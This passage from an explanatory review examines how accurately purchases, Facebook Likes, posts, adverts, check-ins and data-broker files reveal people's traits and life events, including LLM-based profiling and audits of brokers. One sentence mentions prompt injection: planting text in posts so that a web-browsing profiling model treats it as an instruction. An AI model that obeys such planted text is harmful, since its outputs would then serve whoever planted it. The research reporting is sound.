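The test group was also unusual because all 3,781 people in it had at least one of the ten attributes. A marketer would have to classify households with none as well. For life events, the developers write that they excluded people who left the question blank, which leaves 1,636. If so, the model was mostly separating households with a pregnancy from households that had moved or lost a job. But when they discuss the study's limits, they describe the people who left it blank as the comparison group. They say the results apply only to the group they tested. In the full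 dataset, 145 of 5,027 households (2.9%) reported a pregnancy. At that rate, a model with the invented shop's error rates would be correct for roughly 7% of the people it flagged.

The pipeline guessed age only slightly better than a rule that ignores purchases and gives everyone the same value, and it guessed household income about as well as such a rule. Its age guesses were off by 8.8 years on average, while calling everyone 30 would be off by about 10, going by the survey's age bands. Its income guesses were off by 1.27 of the survey's six brackets, most of which are $25,000 wide, and putting everyone in the $50,000 to $74,999 bracket would also be off by about 1.27. Its guesses at education had almost no relation to people's actual ranking (rank correlation of 0.04). Of the households it flagged as having moved, 26% had done so, compared with 22% of all households.

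A bank may estimate income more accurately because it can see wage deposits, while a retailer or data broker with only a shopping history has to guess.

Many of the pipeline's descriptions can't be checked against the survey. The model inferred from the purchase of a personal-development workbook that the buyer had "recently initiated a mental health or therapy journey", with a score of 0.45. It took the purchase of a memoir as a sign that the buyer was re-evaluating their identity, with a score of 0.55. For these items, it had answered "unknown" to everything on the fixed list, and the developers present them as cases where only the free text is informative. The free text may be informative, but people also buy self-help books out of curiosity or for a friend, and the survey had no question about therapy. A company that searched such a database for people in therapy could find this buyer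 but could not tell whether the description was true. The developers left sexual orientation out of the system on ethical grounds, although the survey had asked about it.

### What training on real answers adds

The two methods in the table differ most on smoking, where the trained classifier reached 0.73 and the language model 0.53. The two teams didn't test exactly the same people or treat recent quitters the same way, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The classifier could learn from thousands of survey answers which purchases go with smoking. In a simpler version of the classifier, buying an ashtray or cigarette case raised the odds of a smoker in the household more than twelvefold. The language model had only its general knowledge and a set of compressed tags.

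Berke and colleagues also tested their classifier separately on people who live alone and don't share their account. The AUC for diabetes rose from 0.61 to 0.82, which fits the idea that other people's purchases make a profile less accurate. But this result is shaky because only 61 people in that group had diabetes, and with a fifth of the data held back for testing, it probably depends on about a dozen of them. The AUC for marijuana fell from 0.63 to 0.59.

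The classifier's results for race matter more for credit and employment. It scored 0.81 at predicting from ordinary purchases whether a customer was Black. Customers who bought pickles were more likely to be White and less likely to be Black, and few people would think to hide such a purchase or remove it from a dataset. Berke and colleagues warn that ad delivery systems may unintentionally pick up attributes such as race, and the same could happen in a lender's model that never records race.

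Gender is the easiest to infer. The classifier's AUC was about 0.9, equivalent to being right roughly four times in five. Language models did worse when Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Wears Prada*, gave five of them the purchases of 3,449 people from the same dataset, none of whom shared an account. The models had F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.70. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged people who have an attribute with the share of people with the attribute who get flagged. Some of the errors came from stereotypes. Women in the data bought vehicle lift kits and DVD players more often than men did, yet all five models associated those products with men. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes lowered F1 by 0.008 on average and made them fail to answer in 2% to 7% of cases. The newer model that Mitsuhashi and colleagues used reached 0.79, so some of this weakness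 may disappear as models improve.

In another test on the same data, small models did poorly at guessing income from shopping. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model could read someone's private records and issue a certificate about them without revealing the records. The best small model was off by 1.63 income brackets on average, worse than putting everyone in the middle bracket. The paper used small models deliberately and included income only as an illustration, but its list of possible certificates includes a creditworthiness score for lenders and landlords.

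They also tried to manipulate a score for expertise in electronics. Before manipulation, the score differed from stronger models' scores by 0.45 points out of 10. Adding $20 of carefully chosen purchases to a person's history increased the difference to 1.24 points.

### Models trained on card transactions

Banks and card networks have also begun to train large models on the transactions themselves. These models learn much as language models do, but they predict a person's next payment from earlier ones instead of predicting the next word. After billions of examples, the model can summarise a payment history as a list of numbers. The company can then fine-tune the model for a particular task.

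Visa's model, *TREASURE* (2025), learned from about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders. Its developers tested how well it predicts the merchant, category, city, country and amount of the next purchase, and how well it detects abnormal behaviour. It can process a cardholder's latest 512 transactions, which for most people cover more than two years, quickly enough to use while a payment is going through. *TransactionGPT* (2025) is a similar model for the payments industry that also learned from billions of transactions.

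The digital bank Nubank has even more data, over 100 billion transactions by more than 100 million members. According to *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025), writing out one payment as text takes about 55 tokens, or word fragments, so an ordinary language model that can process 2,048 tokens at once would be limited to about 37 payments. Nubank's model, nuFormer, therefore uses a more compact representation.

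Larger models don't always predict better. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting the cash flow of businesses that apply for loans, reviews several models of this kind. One of them, PRAGMA, only modestly improved predictions of whether a subscription payment would recur the following month, and making it a hundred times larger made almost no difference.

None of these tests involves asking cardholders about themselves, so they don't show how well the models capture traits or life events. A model can predict very well that Nadia will buy coffee on Monday without containing anything that represents "hospital worker". She therefore avoids a false label like the workbook buyer's, but mistakes are harder to find. She could dispute a tag that called her a parent, but neither she nor the bank is likely to notice if the flatmate's rent has shifted a few of several hundred numbers.

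### Recognising an event and forecasting it

Mitsuhashi and colleagues cite a 2020 system by De Caigny, Coussement and De Bock, built to predict four life events from sixty million debit transactions: moving, childbirth, a new relationship and a breakup. They don't compare its accuracy with that of their own system, because the two used data from different banks and defined the events differently.

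Customers' conversations with a bank are another source. *FinLifeBench* (2026), supported by the South Korean bank KakaoBank, tests whether models can reconstruct a person's life events from passing remarks in banking conversations. The people and conversations are fictional. The project's developers call this ability privacy-sensitive and want any system that uses it to get consent before updating a profile and to ask for confirmation before acting on the profile in ways that matter.

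Predicting an event that hasn't begun is harder still. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports a competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. They used survey answers and registers covering the country's whole population, which is more data than any shop has. The best entries reached an F1 of 0.76 from the survey and 0.59 from the registers, and advanced methods, including a large language model, did no better than classical ones. The organisers simulated the randomness of conception and pregnancy and estimated that chance alone would limit any model to an F1 between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey data, so much of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from the data and methods.

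### The Target pregnancy story

The best-known case of inferring a life event from purchases is the US retailer Target's attempt to identify pregnant customers. It falls between recognising an event and forecasting it, because the customer is already pregnant but hasn't told the shop. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a New York Times Magazine article, reports that Target's marketers asked a statistician, Andrew Pole, whether he could identify these customers, even those who didn't want the company to know. The marketers hoped to reach women in the second trimester, before birth records became public and other retailers sent offers too.

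Wherever it could, Target gave each shopper an ID number that linked card payments, coupons, surveys and website visits to details such as age, marital status and estimated salary. Pole started with the company's baby-shower registry, whose members had told Target they were expecting. From their purchases he found about 25 products, among them unscented lotion and certain vitamins, that he could use together to give each shopper a pregnancy score and an estimated due date. Applying the method to other customers produced a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

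In the best-known part of the article, offers that Target had sent to a teenage girl led her father to learn that she was pregnant. Forbes ran a headline saying that Target had figured it out before he did, and many other outlets repeated the story.

The pregnancy project is well documented. Pole described it at an industry conference in 2010 and later to Duhigg, until Target told him to stop talking. The anecdote about the teenager is not well documented. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) points out that the father is anonymous and that nothing in Duhigg's article shows the mailing resulted from Pole's score. The daughter could have been put in the wrong marketing segment by accident. Piatetsky draws on Eric Siegel, who founded the conference and had introduced Pole to Duhigg. Siegel has an obvious interest in defending the field, but the evidence for the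 anecdote is still incomplete.

Siegel and Piatetsky add that Target mixed baby products with unrelated ones so that customers wouldn't feel watched, which makes it less likely that a father would have noticed anything. The statistician Kaiser Fung thinks Target mixed them instead because many of the women who received the coupons weren't pregnant.

Fung's explanation fits the measurements better. Target may well have done better than the 0.78 from Amazon purchases, since Pole had real due dates to learn from and Target sells groceries and toiletries as well as baby goods. But women who sign up to a registry may shop differently from women who keep a pregnancy quiet, and Target has never published its error rates. Even if the anecdote is true, it is very weak evidence of what those rates were. If Target's list had 30,000 names and was wrong about nine in ten, it would still contain 3,000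 pregnant women, and any one of their fathers could have made the news. The other 27,000 would have thrown away their nappy coupons without making the news.

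## How well social media activity and check-ins reveal traits

Likes and posts reveal more than purchases do about a person's race, politics and personality, though the gain for personality is modest. This is because much of what people do on social media is meant to tell others about themselves, while they rarely buy things for that reason. Check-ins can help predict a person's traits even when the person never went to the place they checked in to.

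### Facebook Likes

Much of the later research builds on *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013). They used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had installed the Facebook app myPersonality, taken psychological tests and shared their profiles. The volunteers had a mean of 170 Likes each and a median of 68.

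The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things a person could like, such as a band, a brand or a slogan. They compressed each row into 100 numbers using singular value decomposition, which finds Likes that tend to occur together. Each number roughly measures how closely a person's Likes fit one such pattern. They then fitted regressions to predict the attributes from these numbers, and tested them on people whose data they had held back.

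| What the model had to tell apart | AUC | Where the right answer came from |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White users | 0.95 | Researchers' judgement of profile pictures |
| Men and women | 0.93 | Facebook profile |
| Gay and straight men | 0.88 | "Interested in" field on the profile |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.85 | Facebook profile |
| Christians and Muslims | 0.82 | Facebook profile |
| Lesbian and straight women | 0.75 | "Interested in" field on the profile |
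| Single people and people in a relationship | between 0.65 and 0.73 | Facebook profile |
| Users and non-users of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | between 0.65 and 0.73 | Online survey |
| People whose parents did or did not stay together until they were 21 | 0.60 | Online survey |

Kosinski and colleagues report in their abstract that their model distinguishes gay from straight men "in 88% of cases", but this figure is an AUC. It means that, given one gay man and one straight man, the model would give the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were classified as gay. If the scores follow bell curves, a model with this AUC could identify about 80% of the gay men while wrongly flagging about 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 men, it would flag about 34 of the 43 who are gay and 194 of the 957 who are not, so about six in seven of the men it flagged would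 be straight. Kosinski and colleagues warn that a wrong prediction of this kind could endanger someone's freedom or life.

Some of the contrasts are also easier than those in real life. The model separated Christians from Muslims but was not tested on atheists. Sexual orientation came from users' profiles, so the test covered only people who had stated whom they were interested in. It didn't show that Likes expose people who keep their orientation secret, though the method does not need open declarations. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model relied on popular pages, such as Britney Spears's, that were each only moderately informative.

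For traits measured on a scale, the correlation between values predicted from Likes and actual values was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. By the formula for hit rates, a company using Likes would put about 64% of people on the correct side of the median for openness and 55% for life satisfaction. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence, though the two have no obvious connection.

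Kosinski and colleagues found that openness predicted from Facebook Likes had a correlation of 0.43 with questionnaire scores. This is close to 0.50, the correlation between people's openness scores when they take the same questionnaire twice, and the researchers conclude that Likes are roughly as informative as the questionnaire. That is true, but the questionnaire had only 20 questions for five traits, so it was not a demanding standard. For the other four traits, the correlation for Likes was only about half the correlation between two attempts at the questionnaire.

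### What happened to the early claims about personality

Across the Big Five, the correlations from Likes average 0.34, about twice what Gladstone and colleagues later got from bank records. Reviews that pool many studies have found similar correlations. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, by Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, reports correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) combined 23 studies of Facebook data and also found an average of 0.34.

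I would not read too much into the match, which 17 of those 23 studies made more likely by using the myPersonality data again.

Hinds and Joinson's *Digital data and personality* (2024) pooled 534 results from 42 studies that also covered X, the Chinese platform Weibo, videos and smartphones. The average result was 0.30.

Pooling studies gave weaker results than the more dramatic early ones. *Predicting Active Users' Personality Based on Micro-Blogging Behaviors* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2014) reported correlations of 0.48 to 0.54 on Weibo, and 84% to 92% accuracy at separating high scorers from low ones. But it used 845 features for 547 users, and when a model has more features than people, it can easily pick up patterns that exist only in its own sample. The studies that Marengo and Montag collected show the same problem. One with 250 people had correlations as high as 0.71, while one with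 55,835 people had none above 0.40.

The 2013 personality results have held up, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4, and researchers have not improved on them much. The reviews cover only personality, so they are not evidence for or against the higher figures for race, politics and sexual orientation.

Whether computers judge personality better than people do is less settled. Marengo and Montag cite a 2015 study in which predictions from Likes beat the judgements of users' friends and relatives. But in Hinds and Joinson's review, human raters matched people's own answers more closely than computers did, with correlations from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. The human and computer studies involved different people and materials, so this comparison is only rough.

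Marengo and Montag conclude that personality predictions from social media activity are not good enough to assess individuals, though they may be useful for groups. At a correlation of 0.34, a prediction correctly places a person above or below the median 61% of the time. When Marengo and Montag wrote, online services were already offering personality predictions for individual users.

Income is closer to what a lender wants to know. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used Likes and status updates to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans, a sample representative of US incomes. The correlation between predicted and actual income was up to 0.43, and up to 0.49 when they added facts such as age and education. These predictions are informative, but a lender who can see wages arriving in a bank account has little use for them.

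Profiles can also draw on old activity. *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits* (Marengo and Settanni, 2024) compared 601 adults' personality scores with the pages they had liked up to ten years earlier. Conscientious people had consistently liked fewer leisure and entertainment pages.

### Language models that read posts

The Likes method needs thousands of people whose traits the researchers already know. A language model can instead infer traits from general knowledge, as the Japanese bank's pipeline does with payments. Staab and colleagues set out this approach for social media in 2023. According to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), the early method was to collect a pseudonymous user's posts and comments and ask a model to infer eight kinds of personal attribute.

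Staab and colleagues used labels from people who had read the accounts, not from the account holders. Agreement with these labels shows that a model reads as well as a person, but both can make the same mistake. An annotator who saw Nadia's post about quitting and moving to the sea might wrongly record that she was leaving her job, and a model that reached the same conclusion would be marked correct. *Beyond Data Privacy* adds that much of this research uses clean material chosen because it contains sensitive information, whereas most real posts have little to do with personal attributes.

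Newer work tries to test profiling under more realistic conditions. The benchmark in *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) covers a user's whole public profile, because weak clues add up across posts, and lets the profiler read text in images and search the web and maps. A profiler may not need to collect the posts, since *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports that models with web access can open the profiles themselves. The paper also warns of prompt injection, in which someone plants text that a model will treat as an instruction. A user could do this to distort their own profile.

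*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that models usually give no evidence for their guesses. The system turns a user's posts into a network of facts, each linked to its source post, and cites the posts behind each guess about age, income or occupation. Deleting the cited posts worsened the guesses much more than deleting the same number at random. The citations therefore do identify posts that affect the guesses, which could help someone like Nadia find the joke that misled a profiler.

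### Guessing from the adverts a person sees

Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, checked a language model's guesses about 891 Australian Facebook users against the users' own answers to a demographic questionnaire. The participants had installed a browser plugin that recorded the adverts they saw. The data cover about 435,000 adverts between 2021 and 2023.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first generated a text description of each advert. It then inferred the user's attributes from each browsing session, which averaged about seven adverts, and generated an explanation. It produced the final profile using the explanations from all of a user's sessions.

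With all the sessions, the model got gender right for 75% of people and party preference right for 40%. It chose the right one of seven age brackets for 41%, and was off by less than one bracket on average. Chen and colleagues compared these figures with a rule that always gives the most common answer in Australia as a whole, which was right for 36% on gender and 3% on party. That rule did badly because the volunteers were unlike the country as a whole. Always guessing the other gender would have been right for 64%. Since one of the five party options accounted for only 3% of people, always guessing the most common of the other four would have been right for at least 24%. The model beat these higher baselines too, but by less than the published comparison suggests.

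Income was a failure. The model chose the right one of 12 brackets for 9% of people, the same as the census rule.

Six people also guessed the attributes of 100 sessions. They saw the images, while the models worked from written descriptions. The table gives the best of six models for each attribute, which slightly overstates the models' performance.

| Attribute (number of options) | Random guess | Six people, average | Best model |
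|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 50% | 74% | 76% |
| Age (7) | 14% | 22% | 36% |
| Education (4) | 25% | 34% | 51% |
| Employment (5) | 20% | 38% | 53% |
| Party preference (5) | 20% | 25% | 32% |
| Income (12) | 8% | 9% | 14% |

The models were clearly better than the people at inferring education and employment, but with only 100 sessions, the gaps for political party and income could be due to chance. The models also cost 223 times less and were 52 times faster, which matters more for profiling at scale than a few points of accuracy. Accuracy on gender rose from 60% of sessions with OpenAI's GPT-4o to 76% with its successor, GPT-5, but accuracy on income did not improve.

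The adverts partly reflect what Facebook and its advertisers have already inferred about the user. If they have wrongly inferred that Nadia is a parent, she will see adverts for nappies, and a model that profiles her from those adverts will probably repeat the mistake.

### What check-ins reveal about the people who make them

*You Are Where You Go* (Zhong, Yuan and colleagues, 2015) used Weibo check-ins from 159,530 people in Beijing and Shanghai. All had verified accounts, which required showing the platform's owner documents such as identity cards, so their age and gender data are more reliable than on most social networks. Data on sexual orientation and marital status came from what users chose to put on their profiles.

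A bare list of places was a fairly weak guide. When the researchers treated each place like a Facebook Like and applied the 2013 method, the AUC for gender was 0.75. Adding context raised it to about 0.86. The researchers divided each city into areas bounded by main roads, sorted check-ins by hour and by weekday or weekend, and described each place by its category, its review scores and the words people used about it. These details distinguished a visit to an expensive restaurant at a weekday lunchtime from a visit to a cheap one on a Saturday night.

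Predictions of whether someone had been to university had an AUC of 0.90, perhaps partly because students check in on campus. Age predictions were typically off by about three years, though that is less impressive if most users were young. Marital status was much harder to predict, with an F1 score of 0.38 across four categories, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing.

Zhong and colleagues also tried to predict blood type, which also has four categories, and got 0.31. Blood type has no obvious connection with where people go, so part of the margin over chance for marital status may also come from quirks of the data. They add that people who post check-ins in two very large cities may not be representative of other people.

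Check-ins reveal little about personality. Chorley, Whitaker and Allen (2015), in *Personality and location-based social networks*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 174 volunteers who had checked in 487,396 times between them on Foursquare, then the most popular dedicated check-in app. The researchers had made a prediction for each trait, and none held. The strongest correlation they report for conscientiousness was 0.23, with the number of sociable venues a person had checked in to, such as restaurants and bars. Predicting from that correlation would put 57% of people on the correct side of the median for conscientiousness.

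The researchers had expected conscientious people to check in less, because checking in is a distraction, but they checked in more. The researchers attribute this to organised people being more disciplined about recording where they go. If so, the number of check-ins partly measures how well someone keeps records. Extraversion did not correlate significantly with anything in the study, including visits to sociable venues, so the study does not support an employer treating check-ins at bars as a sign that an applicant is outgoing.

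### Checking check-ins against GPS

*On the Validity of Geosocial Mobility Traces* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2013) tested whether check-ins match where people actually go. The researchers recruited 244 Foursquare users to install an app that recorded their location every minute for an average of two weeks, and collected their check-ins over the same period. They counted any stay of six minutes or more in one place as a visit, and accepted a check-in as genuine if it was within 500 metres and 30 minutes of a visit.

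The average participant made 126 visits and 59 check-ins, and 14 of the check-ins matched a visit. Overall, 75% of check-ins had no matching visit and 89% of visits had no check-in. Even a match doesn't prove that the person was at the place they named, because the test allowed a distance of 500 metres, which can include dozens of venues in a city centre.

Not all of that 75% of check-ins were fake. In 40% of all check-ins, the user was more than 500 metres from the place, which Zhang and colleagues regard as clear falsification. In another 15%, the user had stopped somewhere and also checked in to places nearby. In 13%, the user was passing by at more than four miles an hour. The rest of the 75% fitted no pattern.

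Foursquare gave people reasons to check in falsely. It awarded badges for things like checking in at five different coffee shops, and made whoever had checked in most often at a place its "mayor". Users with more badges had a larger share of remote check-ins (a correlation of 0.49). The participants were keen users, who checked in about four times a day. A comparison group of 47 students, who took part to meet a research requirement, checked in less than once a day, and the timing of their check-ins resembled that of the main group's genuine ones. Casual users, or users of an app without rewards, may therefore falsify much less.

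Besides earning rewards, people check in to signal a persona to others, according to Chorley and colleagues, so they have more reason to announce a smart restaurant than a launderette. Zhang and colleagues summarise two 2011 studies of Foursquare users, by Lindqvist and colleagues and by Cramer, Rost and Holmquist, as showing that people typically don't check in at places they consider boring or private. In the GPS data, the missing visits were mostly to workplaces, shops and places to eat. For about 60% of users, five places accounted for more than half of the missing visits.

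Check-ins overrepresent holidays. *Uncovering patterns of inter-urban trip and spatial interaction* (2013) compared check-ins in China with the number of airline passengers between pairs of cities, and found that people are more likely to check in when they are touring. Someone who goes away for one week a year might therefore appear from their check-ins to travel most of the time.

A profile built from check-ins therefore leaves out most of a person's routine and may include places they never entered. Cleaning the data helps only partly. False check-ins tend to come in bursts, often within minutes of each other, so some are easy to spot. But nearly everyone in the study had false check-ins, and removing the users responsible for 80% of them would also have removed 53% of the genuine check-ins.

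This is consistent with the good results for gender and education on Weibo, because a model can learn which records go with which people even if the records are false. If young men claim to be at a football stadium more often than they go, the claim still helps to predict that a user is a young man. The problem is treating the record as a fact about behaviour. Check-ins may support a sound inference that a user is probably a woman under 30 and still be wrong about whether she goes to casinos.

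### How passive phone location differs

Phones can also record location automatically, through GPS, Wi-Fi or the masts they connect to. These data avoid the worst problems of check-ins, because people don't earn badges for recording them and they include routine trips, such as those to the supermarket or work. Data brokers sell consumer segments based on them.

Phone location records contain errors too. According to Zhang and colleagues, location from phone masts can be wrong by several kilometres, and location from Wi-Fi by hundreds of metres. Records that depend on people making calls also overrepresent home and work. Eum and Roberts studied systematic gaps in phone tracking and tried to fill them using the places each participant visited often. This is reasonable for estimating traffic, but some of a person's recorded visits may then be guesses.

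Personality isn't easy to infer from more complete data either. *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, 2023) pooled studies of phone activity and found small to moderate associations with personality traits. Extraversion was easier to predict from logs of calls and texts than from other phone data.

Accurate location data also doesn't show why someone was at a place. Nadia's phone would correctly place her in a hospital five days a week, but a company that didn't know she worked in the kitchen could easily list her as seriously ill.

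## Commercial profiles compared with the people they describe

The accuracy figures so far come mostly from researchers who built their own models on volunteers' data. Data brokers keep their methods secret and often work with messier data, such as cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. Several research teams have therefore obtained brokers' profiles and compared them with what people say about themselves. The profiles were often little more accurate than chance, and less accurate for poorer people.

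### Three field tests of data brokers

In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) tested more than 90 segments from 19 brokers. They call a segment's positive predictive value its hit rate.

The first test ran in Australia in early 2016. Six ad-buying platforms each received the same order to show a charity's advertisement 100,000 times to men aged 25 to 54. The platforms chose the data and the websites, and the measurement company Nielsen used its own panel and Facebook data to check who saw the ads. On average, 59% of the showings reached men in that age group, with individual platforms ranging from 40% to 72%. These men made up about 26.5% of internet users, so the platforms reached them 2.2 times as often as random showings would have.

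In the other two tests, the team checked the brokers' labels directly, without the platforms. Pureprofile, a company that pays people to answer surveys, had data on its members' ages, genders and interests. For four weeks in late 2016, the researchers matched members' cookies with the cookies that brokers had labelled. For example, if a broker had labelled a member's cookie as male, they checked which gender that member had reported to Pureprofile.

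| Segment | Brokers tested | Average hit rate | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 25 to 54 | 11 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Men | 14 | 42.3% | 50% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 6 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 9 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 10 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in sport | 14 | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in travel | 16 | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in fitness | 8 | 82.1% | 48% |

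Only three of the 14 brokers were right more than half the time when they called someone a man. I am cautious about the baselines, though. The 50% for gender is the share of men in the population, but the relevant figure is their share among Pureprofile's members. If 58% of the members were women, a broker that labelled people at random would have scored 42%, so the brokers may have done no worse than chance. In the combined test of age and gender, most brokers' nearest segment covered men aged 25 to 44, who are about 18% of internet users, so a score of 24.4% is slightly better than chance.

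The travel result probably overstates the brokers' performance. The table's baseline is the 56% of Australians who hold a passport, but members counted as interested in travel if they wanted to travel even once, which surely describes more people.

In households with children, the brokers' "male" labels were right 37.2% of the time, compared with 51.4% in households without. Neumann and colleagues attribute the gap to shared devices, which mix several people's browsing just as a shared card mixes a couple's purchases. That is plausible, but the gap would also appear if most panel members with children were mothers, because a "male" label would then be wrong more often however the broker assigned it.

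Inaccurate data can still be worth buying. Targeting added 151% to the cost of an ordinary banner ad, more than the 123% gain in accuracy from the first test, but only 58% to the cost of a video ad. Neumann said in 2024, in The Record's *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers*, that many brokers' profiles were no better than they had been eight years earlier.

### Wrong labels and wrong people

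Brokers do no better with rarer groups, which advertisers need the most help finding. Between September 2019 and April 2020, a large US technology company tested five brokers' segments of IT decision-makers, the people who choose and pay for a firm's computer systems. Visitors to a group of websites and apps answered a short survey to unlock content. Of the visitors chosen at random, 16% had some say in IT purchases, compared with 9.4% to 11.0% in the three segments that brokers had inferred from online signals. In the other two segments, which came from lists of named people, the figures were 16.1% and 18.2%, not reliably better than random.

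Researchers working with the company went online to look up 1,354 people from the lists, and the listed job title matched what they found for about one in six. The next step, linking a named person to a browser, added more errors. The researchers uploaded 100,000 names to matching services after removing the addresses and phone numbers and altering the email addresses so that none should match. Google and Facebook matched fewer than 1%, but one specialist service still reported matching 74%, almost the same as with the genuine details.

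In *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality*, Konitzer and Rothschild (2026) estimated how often such links lead to the right person. They used 2019 and 2020 data held by PredictWise, a survey company both had worked with. LiveRamp had linked voter records to the advertising identifiers of mobile phones, and Kochava had linked phones to voter records. PredictWise then surveyed the phones' users through apps, and Konitzer and Rothschild compared the age bracket and gender that users gave with those in the linked voter record. Age bracket and gender both matched in 21.8% of 119 LiveRamp links, and in 23.6% of the pairs that Kochava had labelled as matches to an individual.

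Two strangers would often agree too. With five age brackets and two genders, that happens about 10% of the time. If correct links always agree, and π is the share of links that are correct, then for Kochava

0.236 = π + 0.10 × (1 − π)

which gives π = 0.15, or about one link in seven. For LiveRamp the answer is 13%. Supposing that 10% of the correct links disagree because of mistakes in the survey or the voter file raises the figures only to 17% and 15%.

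Much of the problem arises within households. Kochava tied each phone to nearly eight voters on average, so if a phone has one owner, at least 87% of the pairs it returned must have been wrong. The LiveRamp sample is small and not representative, and both datasets predate April 2021, when Apple began requiring apps to ask permission for tracking. The results are therefore weak evidence about either company's current products. An advertiser buying from them at the time would have seen only the match rate, which was 65% for LiveRamp.

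### Who gets the worse profiles

*Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) used five field tests and 15 brokers to find out whom brokers describe badly. People who had higher incomes or lived in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and more likely to have an accurate one. Race, gender and having a white-collar or blue-collar job often mattered too, but in ways that varied between countries. The choice of broker explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Klein reports in *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew* that more expensive data was no better, and that accuracy was also higher for people who were more educated or owned their homes.

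The researchers link the gap to how much time people spend online and how many devices they own. Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic Exclusion*, adds that poorer people's records are harder to match. Brokers match records by name, address, phone number and email address, but the poorest American households move often, sometimes into shelters or short-term housing. Phone companies also reassign almost 35 million US numbers a year, so one person's history can end up attached to another person's. Tucker also reports that researchers studying loans found more misspellings and missing addresses in Black borrowers' records, though she calls this anecdotal.

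Data brokers often have no profile of a person at all. Tucker reports that half of the 14 brokers in the 2019 gender test each had a prediction for fewer than 550 of 35,000 panel members. Those counts seem to include only people labelled as men, so the true coverage may be about double, which is still very low.

Income is only part of the explanation. In *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński (2022) paid the credit bureau and data broker Experian about $518 to add ages to a list of 35,720 registered voters in North Carolina, split equally among four racial and ethnic groups. They compared Experian's ages with those in the voter file, where a false entry can be a crime, and counted an age as correct if it was within a year of the one on file.

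| Voters | Correct age | Wrong age | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| Black | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| Asian | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Hispanic (any race) | 51% | 23% | 27% |

The differences remained after Kaplan and colleagues controlled for age, gender and the poverty rate of the postcode. Age also made a large difference. Experian had the right age for only 32% of Hispanic voters under 26, compared with 65% of those over 54. The study did not cover people who never register to vote, and they are probably even harder to find in a broker's files.

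### What people say about their own profiles

Until October 2018, Facebook let advertisers target users by attributes bought from data brokers, but it didn't show users those attributes. To identify them, Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues recruited volunteers for *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2019). For each of the 507 attributes available in the US, they ran a separate coded ad targeted at the volunteers assigned that attribute, so any volunteer who saw the ad must have been assigned it. A browser extension recorded the ads, and 183 people later rated the attributes without knowing which came from brokers and which from Facebook.

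People rated 1,432 attributes that data brokers had assigned to them, calling 40.6% completely accurate and 40.5% not at all accurate. Of the attributes that Facebook had inferred itself, they called 25.3% not at all accurate. Among the broker attributes, the share rated not at all accurate was 26.1% for purchase habits, one of the better categories, 47.2% for income and wealth (from only 53 ratings), and 60.7% for cars. Brokers had labelled one unemployed student a top executive. Only about a quarter of the faulty attributes had been true in the past, so most of the errors were not just outdated information.

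People judged the large platforms' profiles less harshly. *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead, 2019) describes a Pew survey in which 963 American Facebook users looked at the categories on their own preferences pages, and 27% said the categories did not represent them accurately. Facebook had given 51% a political label, and 73% of those people thought it accurate, according to Marketing Charts' *Facebook Users Uncomfortable With Interest Categorization*. In a 2019 study by Bashir and colleagues, which covered Google, Facebook and smaller brokers, over 52% of participants considered less than half of their listed information relevant.

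Newer studies give similarly mixed results. In *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023), 65 of 133 people called Google's list of their interests moderately or extremely accurate, and another 50 called it somewhat accurate. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), an AI system drew inferences from people's phone data, and the users rated 48.8% of them completely accurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. The system's developers expect a large company's inferences to be more accurate, because it would have far more data and computing power.

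People can also ask brokers for their own files. A researcher who did this for *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), a study of brokers' compliance with California's privacy law, was assigned several age ranges at once and contradictory interests. Two brokers also wrongly guessed that the researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish. Arielle Garcia, a former advertising executive, told The Record that she had seen one person listed as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic donor. She attributed this to brokers earning more when they put each person in more categories.

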